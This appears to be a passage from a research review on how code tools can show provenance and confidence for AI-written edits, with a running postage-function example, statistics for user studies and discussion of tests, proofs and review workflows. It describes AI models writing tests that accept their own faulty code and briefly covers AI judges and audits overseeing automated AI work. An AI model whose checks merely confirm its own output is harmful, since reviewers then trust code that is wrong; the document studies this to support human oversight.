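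All of the AI solutions were correct, so adopting more of the code was sensible. Neither experiment therefore tested whether explanations raise trust or adoption when the code is bad. The nearest evidence is the assertion experiment by Kaufman and Murali, which included wrong assertions and found no overall benefit from explanations. In the postage function, comments could help or mislead the reader. The line under the function's name correctly states the rule, "Standard postage is free on orders of 50 or more". A careful reader can use it to find the fault, but a hurried one may assume the code does what it says.

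### Sources and contradictions

A larger experiment included wrong answers but was not about code. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight factual questions each. An AI answered every question, half of them wrongly. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither.

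| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The first row looks odd because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones.

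Explanations made participants more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 17.2% of the time with an explanation, 21.8% with neither an explanation nor sources, and 31.8% with sources alone. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, which is what a display for AI edits needs to do.

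Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the protection against wrong answers, but it also helped people accept right ones. On these figures, showing both would produce more correct answers overall than showing sources alone if the AI were right more than about 57% of the time, as a coding tool may well be. Sources alone could still be better where missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a good edit.

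Of the 308 participants, 189 opened none of the sources. When the AI was wrong, participants gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time if they had opened a source and 24.2% of the time if they hadn't. Some of this gap may exist because more careful people open more links. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues point out that this is not always true of the sources AI systems provide.

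For the postage function, the obvious source is the page with the shop's postage rules. A tool could quote the relevant sentence next to line 8, so the developer doesn't have to open the page, and link to it in case the AI quoted the wrong rule.

Contradictions in an explanation also helped participants, who answered correctly 30.3% of the time when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself and 16.7% of the time when it was consistent. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and those three questions may also have been easier for other reasons.

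The postage function contains a contradiction of the same kind, between "50 or more" in its description and `> 50` in its code. Kim and colleagues suggest detecting contradictions automatically and highlighting them. A code editor would do this by marking both lines and showing them together. It might work less well than in the experiment, because noticing that `>` excludes 50 takes more thought than comparing two populations.

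### Tests

Passing tests look like firmer evidence than an explanation, but a test is only as good as the answer it expects. Suppose the model that wrote the postage function goes on to write this test:

```
def test_standard_order_of_exactly_50():
    items = [Item(price=50, quantity=1)]
    assert shipping_cost(items) == 5
```

The test uses exactly the right order, runs line 8 and passes. The expected value should be 0, but the model treated what its code does as the intended behaviour. The test may even keep the error in place, because it will fail if a colleague later corrects `>` to `>=`, making the correction look like a mistake.

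Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much this matters using faulty programs that five models had written for three sets of programming exercises. They left out programs that crashed or failed more than half of the reference tests. Each model then wrote tests both in the same conversation as the faulty code and in a new conversation with only the task description. A fault counted as caught if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

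Tests written after the code caught about 14% of the faults, and tests written from the description alone caught about 25%. The same models wrote both sets, so the improvement came from not showing them the code. In a related comparison, giving a model both the description and the code worked hardly better than giving it the code alone, which suggests that models mostly follow the code when they have it. Asking them to reason step by step or check their own tests did not solve the problem.

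The usual summary of a test run would not show the difference. Average *coverage*, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, was between 95% and 99% for both sets of tests. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) also warns that coverage of faulty code is a poor indicator of whether the tests will catch the fault. "All tests passed, 98% coverage" is therefore a poor summary to display without more detail.

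A passing test is evidence that code is right only to the extent that the test would have failed if the code were wrong. Suppose 80 of every 100 edits are right, and right edits always pass:

| Share of faulty edits the tests catch | Faulty edits that pass | Passing edits that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (written after the code) | 17.2 of 20 | 82% |
| 25% (written from the description) | 15 of 20 | 84% |
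| 90% (an invented figure for a strong independent check) | 2 of 20 | 98% |

With the first kind of test, a green tick raises the chance that an edit is right only from 80% to 82%. The researchers chose faults that were hard to find, so tests would do better against obvious mistakes. The programs were also short exercises, and the models included small ones such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

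Hiding the code removes one source of shared error, but a model that misreads the request can still write the faulty test without seeing line 8. A different model might make the same mistake, since the wording could mislead both. A person who knows the shop's rules is a more independent check, as is a test that was in the project before the edit.

Other studies confirm that the hard part of writing a test is working out the expected answer. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that when models saw faulty code, only about 3% of the tests they wrote failed on that code and passed on the corrected version. This figure is lower partly because it counts individual tests, and one good test is enough to catch a fault. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), models received a clear description of the intended behaviour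 and inputs known to trigger the faults, yet their tests caught at most about 30% of the faults.

AI-written tests do much better when somebody has already identified the problem. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), a model given a description of each bug and its fix wrote tests that caught 20 of 29 real bugs, while the projects' existing human-written tests caught 5. The comparison favours the model, because the people who wrote the existing tests didn't know about these bugs, but it does show how useful outside information can be. If a customer complains about paying postage on an order of exactly 50, for example, a model can turn the complaint into a test that expects postage of 0. If that test fails before the repair and passes afterwards, that is good evidence that the bug is gone.

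A display of tests should show who or what wrote each test, whether the writer had seen the code, and the expected result. A developer can check "An order of exactly 50 should cost 5" against the shop's rules, but "12 tests passed" doesn't include an expected result to check.

### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every possible input, whereas a test tries only particular ones. To prove a property of the postage function, someone first writes it in a precise formal language, for instance that every standard order with a total of 50 or more costs 0 to ship. A person or an AI then writes a proof, and a program called a *proof checker* verifies each step. The checker rejects faulty reasoning whoever wrote it, so an AI-written proof avoids the main weakness of an AI-written explanation. With `>` in line 8, nobody could prove this property, because it is false for an order of exactly 50.

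The weak point is the choice of property. A model that derives the property from the faulty code could state that every standard order *above* 50 ships free. The code satisfies that property, so the proof would succeed, but the shop would still charge the customer for shipping. The property could also leave something out, such as express delivery. A proof may also rely on a simplified version of the program, such as one that treats prices as exact numbers when the real program rounds them.

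Somebody therefore has to judge whether the property is the right one. This is much like judging an assertion, which programmers did poorly in Kaufman and Murali's experiment, and a formal property can be harder to read than a line of Python. A display should state the property in plain words, preferably with an example at each boundary, because a badge with only the word "proved" hides the property, which is the one part a person still needs to check.

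### Arranging the evidence in layers

A change across many files can come with more evidence than anyone will read. Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, worked with JetBrains on a design that reveals it in stages. Seventeen practitioners began by listing the difficulties of reviewing AI changes to several files, and voted on how serious they were. Problems of trust received 12 of the 17 votes for "dangerous". The researchers narrowed down the list, and seven of the practitioners returned to sketch solutions and arrange them into a workflow:

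| Level | What the reviewer sees | What it might reveal about the postage function |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Overview | Diagrams of the change, a guided explanation from the AI, and how many tokens it spent on each part | The change adds a rule for free postage |
| 2. File analysis | A risk level for each file and line, warnings from an AI "judge", and limits on what the agent can do | A warning about line 8, if the judge notices the fault |
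| 3. Code snippets | Small groups of changes that have to go together, linked to the relevant parts of the prompt and the AI's reasoning | Line 8 together with the request for free postage on orders of 50 or more |

At the first level, the reviewer learns what the change is for and how its parts fit together. At the second, they decide which files need the most attention. At the third, they examine one group of changes at a time. A group is the smallest set of changes that can go into the project without breaking the build or the tests, so it may include lines from several files.

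The researchers then built a partly interactive prototype and showed an animated demonstration of it in a survey. They discarded 54 of the 97 responses as apparently AI-generated, leaving 43. On a five-point scale, the average ratings were 3.50 for the overview, 3.69 for file analysis and 3.91 for code snippets. Of the respondents, 67% agreed that the tool would help them assess whether AI changes were trustworthy, and 63% expected it to make reviewing less work than their current tools do.

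These are opinions about a demonstration. Respondents did not review any code with the prototype, and Gullstrand Heander and colleagues did not measure whether it helped anyone catch errors. About a third of the respondents had also taken part in the earlier workshops, so they may have been inclined to like the result. Several respondents wanted to move freely between the levels instead of following a fixed order, and several doubted that limits on the agent belonged in a review tool.

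The layers also mix evidence of very different strength. The guided explanation and the reasoning come from the model that wrote the change. The judge is another AI, and Gullstrand Heander and colleagues acknowledge that its verdicts can be as opaque as the code it assesses. The risk levels are more independent because they are based on the project's history, with changes to rarely edited files and lines rated as riskier. But a newly written function has no history of its own, so the risk levels could not single out line 8. The link to the prompt looks more promising for this kind of fault, if the prompt states the rule correctly.

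## Choosing between provenance, confidence or both

A team that uses AI edits should record provenance for all of them, show most of that record only on request, and display confidence scores only where they have predicted faults in the team's own code. This advice rests on reasoning, because no published experiment seems to have compared how developers respond to the same edits with each kind of display.

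*Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) comes closest to comparing provenance with confidence, but it is about AI answers based on a document. Participants saw some designs that scored how factual an answer was and others that marked the parts of the document it came from. They ranked the source designs against each other and a plain version, so the study doesn't show whether scores or sources helped more. A link to a source passage also differs from a record of who wrote some code. Rahman and colleagues compare their survey with eight related studies of AI code, none of which combines provenance with confidence either.

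### A hundred edits, eleven of them faulty

Suppose a team has 100 edits to review, and 11 are faulty. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A display can help reviewers choose what to check only if the edits it marks are faulty more often than the rest. The last column of the table gives each display's skill score as a forecast, where the forecast for each edit is the average fault rate of its group.

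| What the display marks | Edits marked | Faulty edits among them | Faulty edits among the rest | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI code, if AI wrote 90 edits | 90 | 10 (11.1%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 0.00 |
| AI code, if AI wrote 20 edits | 20 | 6 (30%) | 5 of 80 (6.3%) | 0.09 |
| Low confidence, from a fairly good predictor | 20 | 7 (35%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 0.15 |
| Low confidence, from a weak predictor | 20 | 4 (20%) | 7 of 80 (8.8%) | 0.02 |

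If AI wrote 90 of the edits, the label doesn't help developers choose which ones to check, because 11.1% of the labelled edits are faulty, compared with 11% of all edits. If AI wrote only 20, the label is quite useful. A developer with time to check 20 edits would cover 6 faulty ones by checking those labelled as AI-written, compared with an average of 2.2 by picking at random.

The better confidence flag covers 7 faulty edits but leaves 4 unflagged, and a developer who assumes unflagged edits are safe will probably miss those 4. The flag's skill of 0.15 is about what the better methods achieved on short pieces of code. The weaker flag covers fewer faulty edits than the provenance label does when AI wrote 20 edits, so neither kind of display is always better.

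The share of code that AI writes limits the label's value. With 90 AI edits and 11 faulty edits in total, at most 12.2% of the AI edits could be faulty, even if people made no mistakes. At Google, 75% of new code was AI-generated in April 2026, according to its chief executive, quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026). At that share, the limit would be 14.7%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) also cites figures of 75% or more for Anthropic and OpenAI.

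The share is lower elsewhere. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), more than 15,000 professional developers estimated how they had produced the previous month's code. On average, agents wrote about 47% of it, and developers wrote 38% with some AI help and 27% by hand. (The shares add up to more than 100% because JetBrains averaged the midpoints of broad answer ranges.) If AI wrote 50 of the 100 edits and 7 of the 11 faulty ones, 14% of AI edits and 8% of human edits would be faulty, and the label's skill would be only 0.01.

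Teams differ a lot in how much of their code agents write, so each should use its own figures. About 22% of the developers JetBrains surveyed had agents write more than 80% of their code, while respondents working mainly in C or C++ wrote 38% of theirs by hand.

A fuller provenance record might be more useful than a label because it can divide the AI edits into groups. If the agent skipped the tests on 15 of its 90 edits, and 5 of those 15 are faulty, the edits marked "tests not run" have a 33% fault rate. A team would have to find such a pattern in its own records before relying on it.

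### Choosing by task

| Task | What to show | Level of detail | If confidence is poorly calibrated | If provenance is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a completion | Confidence | A mark on the most doubtful line or two | Show no marks | The decision is unaffected, but repair the recording |
| Reviewing an agent's pull request | Provenance and the results of checks | A short summary, with line-by-line details on request | Point to complex or untested code instead | Mark lines "not recorded" and ask the person who submitted them |
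| Tracing a fault months later | Provenance | The faulty line, with its prompt, session and later changes | Ignore the old value | Run a failing test on older versions to find the change that caused the fault |
| Auditing | Provenance, plus confidence summarised over many edits | Each change, with who approved it and on what evidence | Report the miscalibration as a finding | Report how much code has no record |

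A developer deciding whether to accept a completion already knows that the dimmed text at the cursor came from AI, so a provenance badge adds nothing. A confidence mark can distinguish one line from another. The tool should still save the model and the request in the background, because that information is hard to reconstruct later. If recent test results show that the marks do no better than the average rate, the team should turn them off.

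Reviewers of an agent's pull request often need to know who can answer for the change. When Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers what would make them stop a review and ask for more, 29.3% chose unclear ownership for AI pull requests and 14.6% for human ones. A name alone may not help much, since about as many respondents wanted a named maintainer for AI pull requests (12.6%) as for human ones (13.8%). But the statement "I can explain and maintain this change" was about twice as popular for AI pull requests. The summary should therefore include what the submitter personally checked and which questions remain open.

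The display should also show whether anyone other than the developer who started the agent has reviewed the code, rather than only that it was "reviewed". In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests in public GitHub projects. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the share for human pull requests. But for 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent, compared with a similar figure of 21.5% for human pull requests. Agent code appears to get more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

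The order of information on the page also matters. Respondents in the survey by Rahman and colleagues said they would run the code earlier and read the description later for an AI pull request than for a human one. A tool could follow that order by putting test results and instructions for running the code above the agent's account of its work. No good evidence yet supports showing a confidence value for a change across many files.

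**Tracing a fault.** A team tracing a fault already knows the code is wrong, so the tool's earlier confidence value is useful only for checking how well the tool was calibrated. Provenance can show how the fault arose. If a customer complains about paying postage on an order of exactly 50, the prompt shows whether the person asked for the wrong rule or the agent misread the right one. Jarmak adds that the fault may come from a later human change, a merge, or a change in the systems around the code. Spinellis points out in *Documenting AI-generated code commits* that the same record can help find other faults with a similar cause. Here, the team might check every comparison the agent wrote in the same session.

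**Auditing.** Traditional controls assume that the auditor can question the author, but *Agentic process evidence* points out that an agent can't be questioned after its session ends. A provenance record can show what the agent did and who approved it, but not that the approver understood the code.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing that understanding directly in AI research. In their comprehension audits, the people responsible for a piece of work would explain it to independent auditors without AI help. If they could not, development of anything that depended on the work would stop. One piece of work might include hundreds of agent runs, so auditors would need records showing which runs belong to it and who directed them.

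If the team uses confidence flags, auditors should also read some of the unflagged edits, as Jarmak advises for automated monitors generally. In the example with 4 faulty edits among 80 unflagged ones, an auditor who read 20 of the 80 would come across one faulty edit on average. This gives a rough estimate of how many faulty edits the flag misses, whereas reading only flagged edits would give no estimate.

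Auditors also can't assume that unlabelled code was written by a human. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that commits visibly attributed to AI rose from 1.6% of non-bot activity in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026 in the projects it tracked. Constantin (2026) reports in *GitHub Universe* that agents now start 40% of pull requests. The figures cover different projects, dates and units, but part of the gap is probably AI code that nobody labelled.

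### When the signals agree, conflict or crowd the screen

Confidence values often exist only for AI edits, because a person typing code doesn't produce token probabilities. A low-confidence mark based on those probabilities already implies that AI wrote the line, so an AI badge beside it wastes space.

Provenance does help with the lines that have no mark. Suppose AI wrote 90 of the 100 edits and the better flag can assess only those:

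| Group | Edits | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI, flagged | 20 | 7 (35%) |
| AI, assessed but not flagged | 70 | 3 (4.3%) |
| Human, not assessed | 10 | 1 (10%) |

In this example, the human edits are riskier than the unflagged AI edits, but the two groups look the same on a screen that shows only flags. The display needs to show which lines the tool never assessed.

When provenance and confidence agree, readers can also end up counting the same evidence twice. If a team has already lowered a model's confidence values because of its poor record, a separate warning about the model adds no new reason for doubt. It is better to use the model's name when computing the confidence value.

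Many apparent conflicts between provenance and confidence disappear once the display makes clear what the confidence value predicts. For example, an edit can have a 0.95 chance of passing the tests even when the provenance record shows that the model wrote those tests after seeing its own faulty code.

Other conflicts arise because one signal is out of date. The result of a relevant check should replace a prediction of that result.

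To avoid crowding the screen, a review page could show one line of provenance for the whole pull request, mark a handful of lines, and reveal everything else on request. Jarmak warns that reviewers may stop noticing an AI label if nearly every change carries one. A team that uses AI for nearly every change could instead label the human-written code and the code with no provenance record.

### What the published advice rests on

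Much of the published advice takes a finding from an experiment and adds a recommendation that the experiment did not test:

| Advice | Source | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight code that people are likely to edit | Microsoft | An experiment in which people worked faster than with low-probability marks, but without a reliable gain in correctness |
| Show reviewers how complex the code is | Singh and colleagues | An experiment on complexity, but not on showing it |
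| Say that AI wrote the code, and link to its context, tests and later changes | Jarmak | A 28-person experiment on telling people, and Jarmak's own judgement on the links |
| Separate generated evidence from evidence a person has checked | Rahman and colleagues | Stated preferences of 239 practitioners |
| Make clear who contributed what and which tools they used | *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* | Practitioners' opinions |
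| Record the tool, model and prompts with each commit | Spinellis | Expert opinion |

In *Visual uncertainty highlighting*, Microsoft suggests that highlighting code that is likely to be edited could reduce over-reliance. The experiment it cites, by Vasconcelos and colleagues, didn't show such a reduction. Microsoft also warns that such measures can backfire, and its safer advice is that designers test them with their own users.

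In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh and colleagues recommend displaying complexity because reviewers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex. That is a good reason to try displaying it, but reviewers may already notice that code is complex and still not know what to check.

Rahman and colleagues state that their proposals follow from what reviewers said and that the survey did not test any tool. The advice in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) is similarly based on practitioners' doubts about letting AI both write and review code. Such opinions help identify what information people miss and which displays they would turn off, but they are poor evidence about whether those displays help reviewers catch errors. Reviewers say they want to know which code is AI-generated, yet the largest label experiment found no detectable effect on their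 decisions.

When a careless approval would do serious harm, Jarmak recommends asking reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the AI's recommendation. An experiment outside programming, with 199 people, supports this advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that making people think before accepting AI advice reduced over-reliance, which explanations had not done. A tool could likewise hide its confidence value until the reviewer has given a verdict. That might suit a change to payment code, but it would be far too slow for completions.

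### Would better tests make both displays unnecessary?

A sceptic could argue that a team should put its effort into tests instead of either display. Tests check what the code does, whereas a provenance label identifies only who wrote it and a confidence value only estimates whether it works. Reviewers are also short of time. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that after firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer, drew more comments and led to revisions more often. This bottleneck kept some of the gain in coding productivity from turning into more finished software, and a display that takes time to read without helping reviewers find errors makes the bottleneck worse.

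Better tests could weaken the case for a confidence flag, as the 100 edits illustrate. Suppose better tests expose 6 of the 11 faults before review, and the agent repairs them. Suppose also that 5 of those 6 were in flagged edits, since a flag that predicts test failures tends to mark the faults that tests can find. The 20 flagged edits would then include 2 faulty ones (10%), and the other 80 would include 3 (3.8%). The flag's skill would fall from 0.15 to about 0.01. The tests would also run again after every later change, without taking up a reviewer's time.

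This is a good argument for writing the tests first, and for leaving confidence marks off an agent's pull request if they add nothing once the tests have passed. It is a weaker argument against using confidence without displaying it. Somebody has to decide which cases to test and what the right answers are, and disagreement between several AI versions of the same function can help choose the cases. If some versions of the postage function charge 5 for an order of exactly 50 and others charge nothing, the tool can ask the developer which is right and turn the answer into a test. The developer then sees a question about the shop's rules instead of a shaded line. A correct answer would settle this case permanently, but nobody seems to have tested whether developers answer such questions well.

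Tests can't replace provenance either. A passing test doesn't show who asked for the code or who can maintain it. How far to trust the pass also depends on who or what wrote the test, so even a team that relies mainly on tests needs to record where those tests came from. Most of that record can stay hidden until someone needs it.

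## Testing whether a display helps users catch errors

A tool team can test a display by giving developers both right and wrong edits, showing the display to a random selection of the developers, and counting the wrong edits accepted and the right edits rejected in each group. If the team counts only the wrong edits, it may mistake a display that makes developers suspicious of everything for one that helps them find errors. Detecting a modest benefit takes several hundred people, more than most of the experiments described so far had.

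### Choosing the edits

Suppose each participant reviews 20 short edits, four of them wrong. At about 100 seconds an edit, roughly the pace of the assertion experiment, that takes a little over half an hour. For people who see confidence marks, the mixture could be:

| Edit | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong, with the fault on a marked line | 2 |
| Wrong, with a mark on some other line | 1 |
| Wrong, with no mark | 1 |
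| Right, with a mark | 4 |
| Right, with no mark | 12 |

Three of the seven marked edits are wrong, compared with one of the 13 unmarked edits. As a forecast of which edits are wrong, the marks have a skill score of 0.18, about the same as the better methods achieved on short code.

A test needs some faults outside the code that the display marks, because marks can draw attention away from the rest. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed programs with planted issues. Some reviews started from ChatGPT's comments, which covered 42% of the planted issues on average. Developers who had these comments found a median of 50% of the issues, the same as developers without them, and concentrated on the lines ChatGPT had mentioned. When the comments covered every planted issue, developers usually reported them all. A test with every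 fault on a marked line would similarly overstate how much the display helps.

The wrong edits should be mistakes the team's own model made. If a researcher changes `>=` to `>` by hand, the model may give the new symbol an unusually low probability, and the marks will seem more useful than they would be on real mistakes. The team also has to check that the right edits are right, using thorough tests and at least two reviewers. In the earlier experiment, one wrong assertion fooled 90% of the people who saw it, so each person's 20 edits should come from a larger pool to keep the result from depending on four particular faults.

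### Assigning people to groups

| Group | What people see beside the code |
|---|---|
| No display | Nothing |
| Provenance | The model, the prompt and the tests the agent ran |
| Confidence | Marks on doubtful lines |
| Both | The provenance details and the marks |
| Miscalibrated confidence | Marks from confidence values that are too high |

The team randomly assigns each person to one group for the whole study. Letting everyone try every display would take fewer people, but someone who has learned from the marks to check comparisons may keep checking them after the marks disappear.

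Every group needs the shop's postage rule, because nobody can judge the function without it. If only the provenance group saw the rule, as part of the prompt, the test would measure the value of having a specification. Everyone should also know that AI wrote all the edits. The provenance display then gives its group more useful information than an "AI-generated" badge would, and the team doesn't have to invent human authors.

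For the miscalibrated group, the team can copy Li and colleagues, who kept the AI's accuracy fixed and changed only the confidence it displayed. Adding 0.1 to every confidence value without changing the threshold for a mark would remove the marks from some doubtful lines. If this group does as well as the group with accurate marks, people may not be using the marks much. The team should tell participants about the deception afterwards.

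### What to record

Participants accept, reject or repair each edit. Anyone who doesn't accept an edit should say what is wrong with it, so that the team can distinguish people who found the fault from those who disliked a variable name. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in both labelled and unlabelled code, so scoring answers like these would have shown whether the label helped people find them.

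The editor can record the time spent on each edit, and a short questionnaire can measure workload. At the end, participants should also estimate how many of the 20 edits were wrong, which can help explain their poor decisions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between misjudging how often the AI is right and making poor use of what is shown about a particular case. Someone who thinks half the edits are wrong may reject too many, and telling them the true rate might be enough to fix that.

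### Better judgement or more caution

Suppose one group accepts 80% of correct edits and 40% of incorrect ones, while another accepts 60% and 20%. The second group accepts half as many incorrect edits but rejects twice as many correct ones.

*Signal detection theory*, a standard method in psychology, separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to give one answer. It treats each edit as producing some amount of doubt in the developer. Wrong edits produce more doubt on average, but the two bell curves overlap, and the developer rejects any edit whose doubt exceeds a personal limit. *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. The *criterion*, written *c*, is the position of the limit. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the method to AI advice in this way:

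```
d′ = z(share of right edits accepted) − z(share of wrong edits accepted)
c  = −½ × [z(share of right edits accepted) + z(share of wrong edits accepted)]
```

The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 80% becomes 0.84. Percentages below 50 become negative, so 40% becomes -0.25. The value of *c* is negative when users are ready to accept edits and positive when they are cautious.

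| Group | Right edits accepted | Wrong edits accepted | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Criterion (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 40% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| Second group | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | +0.29 |
| A more discerning group | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Programmers in the assertion experiment | 73.9% | 51.0% | 0.62 | −0.33 |

The first two groups are equally good at telling right edits from wrong ones, but the second is warier. Overall accuracy doesn't show this because it depends on how many of the edits are right. If 80 of every 100 edits are right, the first group makes 76 correct decisions and the second makes 64. If only 20 are right, the first makes 64 and the second makes 76. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that oversee other models, also notes that accuracy scores can change either because a judge tells the difference better or because it has become more suspicious.

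Across ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos, Berger and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the AI adopted its advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those averages give a sensitivity of only about 0.43 and a criterion of +0.63. Because the AI was usually right, these people were too cautious, whereas the programmers judging assertions accepted too readily. Explaining the AI's advice did not consistently improve sensitivity.

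Sensitivity can also mislead by itself. A group that accepts 99% of right edits and 89% of wrong ones has a sensitivity of 1.10 too, although it stops hardly any mistakes. The best criterion depends on how common wrong edits are and how much harm they do. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which covers tests of people's skill in using AI, gives a formula that amounts to this for code edits:

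```
threshold = (right edits / wrong edits) × (cost of rejecting a right edit / cost of accepting a wrong one)
```

A developer should reject an edit when the ratio of how likely a wrong edit is to produce what they see to how likely a right edit is to produce it reaches a threshold. That threshold is the number of right edits per wrong edit, divided by how many times worse it is to accept a wrong edit than to reject a right one. With 80 right edits and 20 wrong ones, and accepting a wrong edit four times as bad, the threshold is 4 × ¼, or 1. The first two groups then do equally well, because out of every 100 edits the second group rejects 16 more right ones and 4 more wrong ones than the first. The second group's extra caution is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong edit is more than four times as bad as rejecting a right one.

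Individual scores need a correction because many people will accept none of their four wrong edits, and *z* of 0% is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so 0 out of 4 becomes 0.5 out of 5, or 10%. Individual scores are still very rough with so few wrong edits per person, so the team should rely on comparisons between whole groups.

### How many people the test needs

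Suppose that people without a display accept 50% of wrong edits, and the team wants to detect a fall to 40%. It sets the test at the 5% level, meaning a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. It also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. If each person judges one wrong edit, the calculation is:

```
people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)²
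                 ≈ 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01
                 ≈ 385
```

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The difference is squared, so halving it makes the required sample size about four times as large.

Four wrong edits per person reduce the number, but not to a quarter, because a careless reviewer tends to be careless every time. If two judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.2 (an invented figure that the team would have to check in a pilot), four judgements are worth about as much as two and a half from different people:

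| Fall in wrong edits accepted | People per group, one wrong edit each | People per group, four wrong edits each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 45% | 1,562 | 625 |
| 50% to 40% | 385 | 154 |
| 50% to 30% | 91 | 37 |

Five groups of 154 make 770 people. A team that can't recruit that many could compare only its preferred display with no display, which requires 308 people.

Showing that a display improves sensitivity takes more participants, because it requires estimating two acceptance rates in each group, and each adds uncertainty. If wrong edits accepted fall from 50% to 40% while right edits accepted stay at 80%, detecting the gain in sensitivity takes about 890 people per group, with each person reviewing one right and one wrong edit. Testing several displays also takes more people, because each added comparison makes a chance difference more likely. Detecting the fall in wrong edits accepted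 takes 385 people per group at the 5% significance level, but about 547 if that level is divided by four to allow for four comparisons.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) used that correction in a four-group experiment on reliance, yet needed only 244 people in total because it planned for a "moderate" effect, the default in its software. For a single decision to accept or reject, that is comparable to a rate falling from 50% to about 26%, and few displays are likely to help that much. The study recruited 314 people to allow for exclusions and ended up with 249, so a tool team should also recruit extra people.

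### Reading a result of "no difference"

The label experiment by Singh and colleagues found no clear effect on decisions. If about 96 people in each group judged a wrong revision, the experiment had less than a 30% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 40%.

With 385 people per group, an observed difference of zero would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. That would be good evidence against a ten-point benefit, but not against a five-point one. The team should therefore decide before the test how small a benefit would still justify the display, and report the margin of error with the result.

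Small experiments can also exaggerate effects. With 96 people per group, a difference must be about 14 points or more to be statistically significant, so if the true effect is ten points, every significant result in the right direction will overstate it. The 28-person study in which people repaired more bugs when they knew that AI wrote the code may have overstated the effect for the same reason.

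### Trust and acceptance as stand-ins for success

A trust questionnaire takes much less effort than checking users' decisions, but it can miss serious harm, as it did with the overconfident display in the city-photograph experiment.

Acceptance is no better a measure of success. Baltes and colleagues warn that equating trust with acceptance is potentially harmful because researchers then can't distinguish appropriate from inappropriate trust.

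### Labels that people miss or don't believe

Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, analysed the choices that 93 students and professionals made between pairs of patches. Language models had written all the patches, but after each choice the researchers told the participant that a human had written one of the two and let them switch. Participants abandoned their choice in 17.2% of cases when told that a language model had written it, and in 6.5% when told that a human had.

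About 73% of the written explanations for the final choice did not mention where the patches came from, but people may still have noticed this information and been influenced by it. Researchers should therefore ask participants what was on the label and what the marks meant. These questions, called *manipulation checks*, should come after the last edit, because asking earlier would draw attention to the display.

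People may also notice a label and reject it. In *Same Feedback, Different Source*, Morris and Maes (2026) gave 148 people a programming tutorial with feedback on their code. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the feedback, but the researchers told 50 people that it came from a human teaching assistant, and 23 of them (46%) did not believe it. The 27 who believed it or were unsure spent an average of 948 seconds on each part of the tutorial, compared with 741 for people who waited equally long for feedback labelled as AI. The 23 who did not believe it wrote shorter and simpler programs than people who saw the AI label.

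It is safer to compare everyone in the groups they were assigned to, then report the believers separately as a weaker result. Morris and Maes dropped the disbelievers from their main analysis, but people decide for themselves whether to believe a label, so those who remain are no longer a random selection. Disbelievers might be more sceptical or less interested in the task to begin with. The two subgroups looked similar before the tutorial, which is reassuring, but they were small.

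Disbelief also makes effects harder to detect. If a label lowers acceptance of wrong edits by ten percentage points among the 54% of people who don't reject the label, and has no effect on the rest, the average fall is 5.4 points. Detecting that takes about 1,340 people per group, compared with 385 for a ten-point fall. This should be less of a problem with true labels, and people in the tutorial readily believed the AI label.

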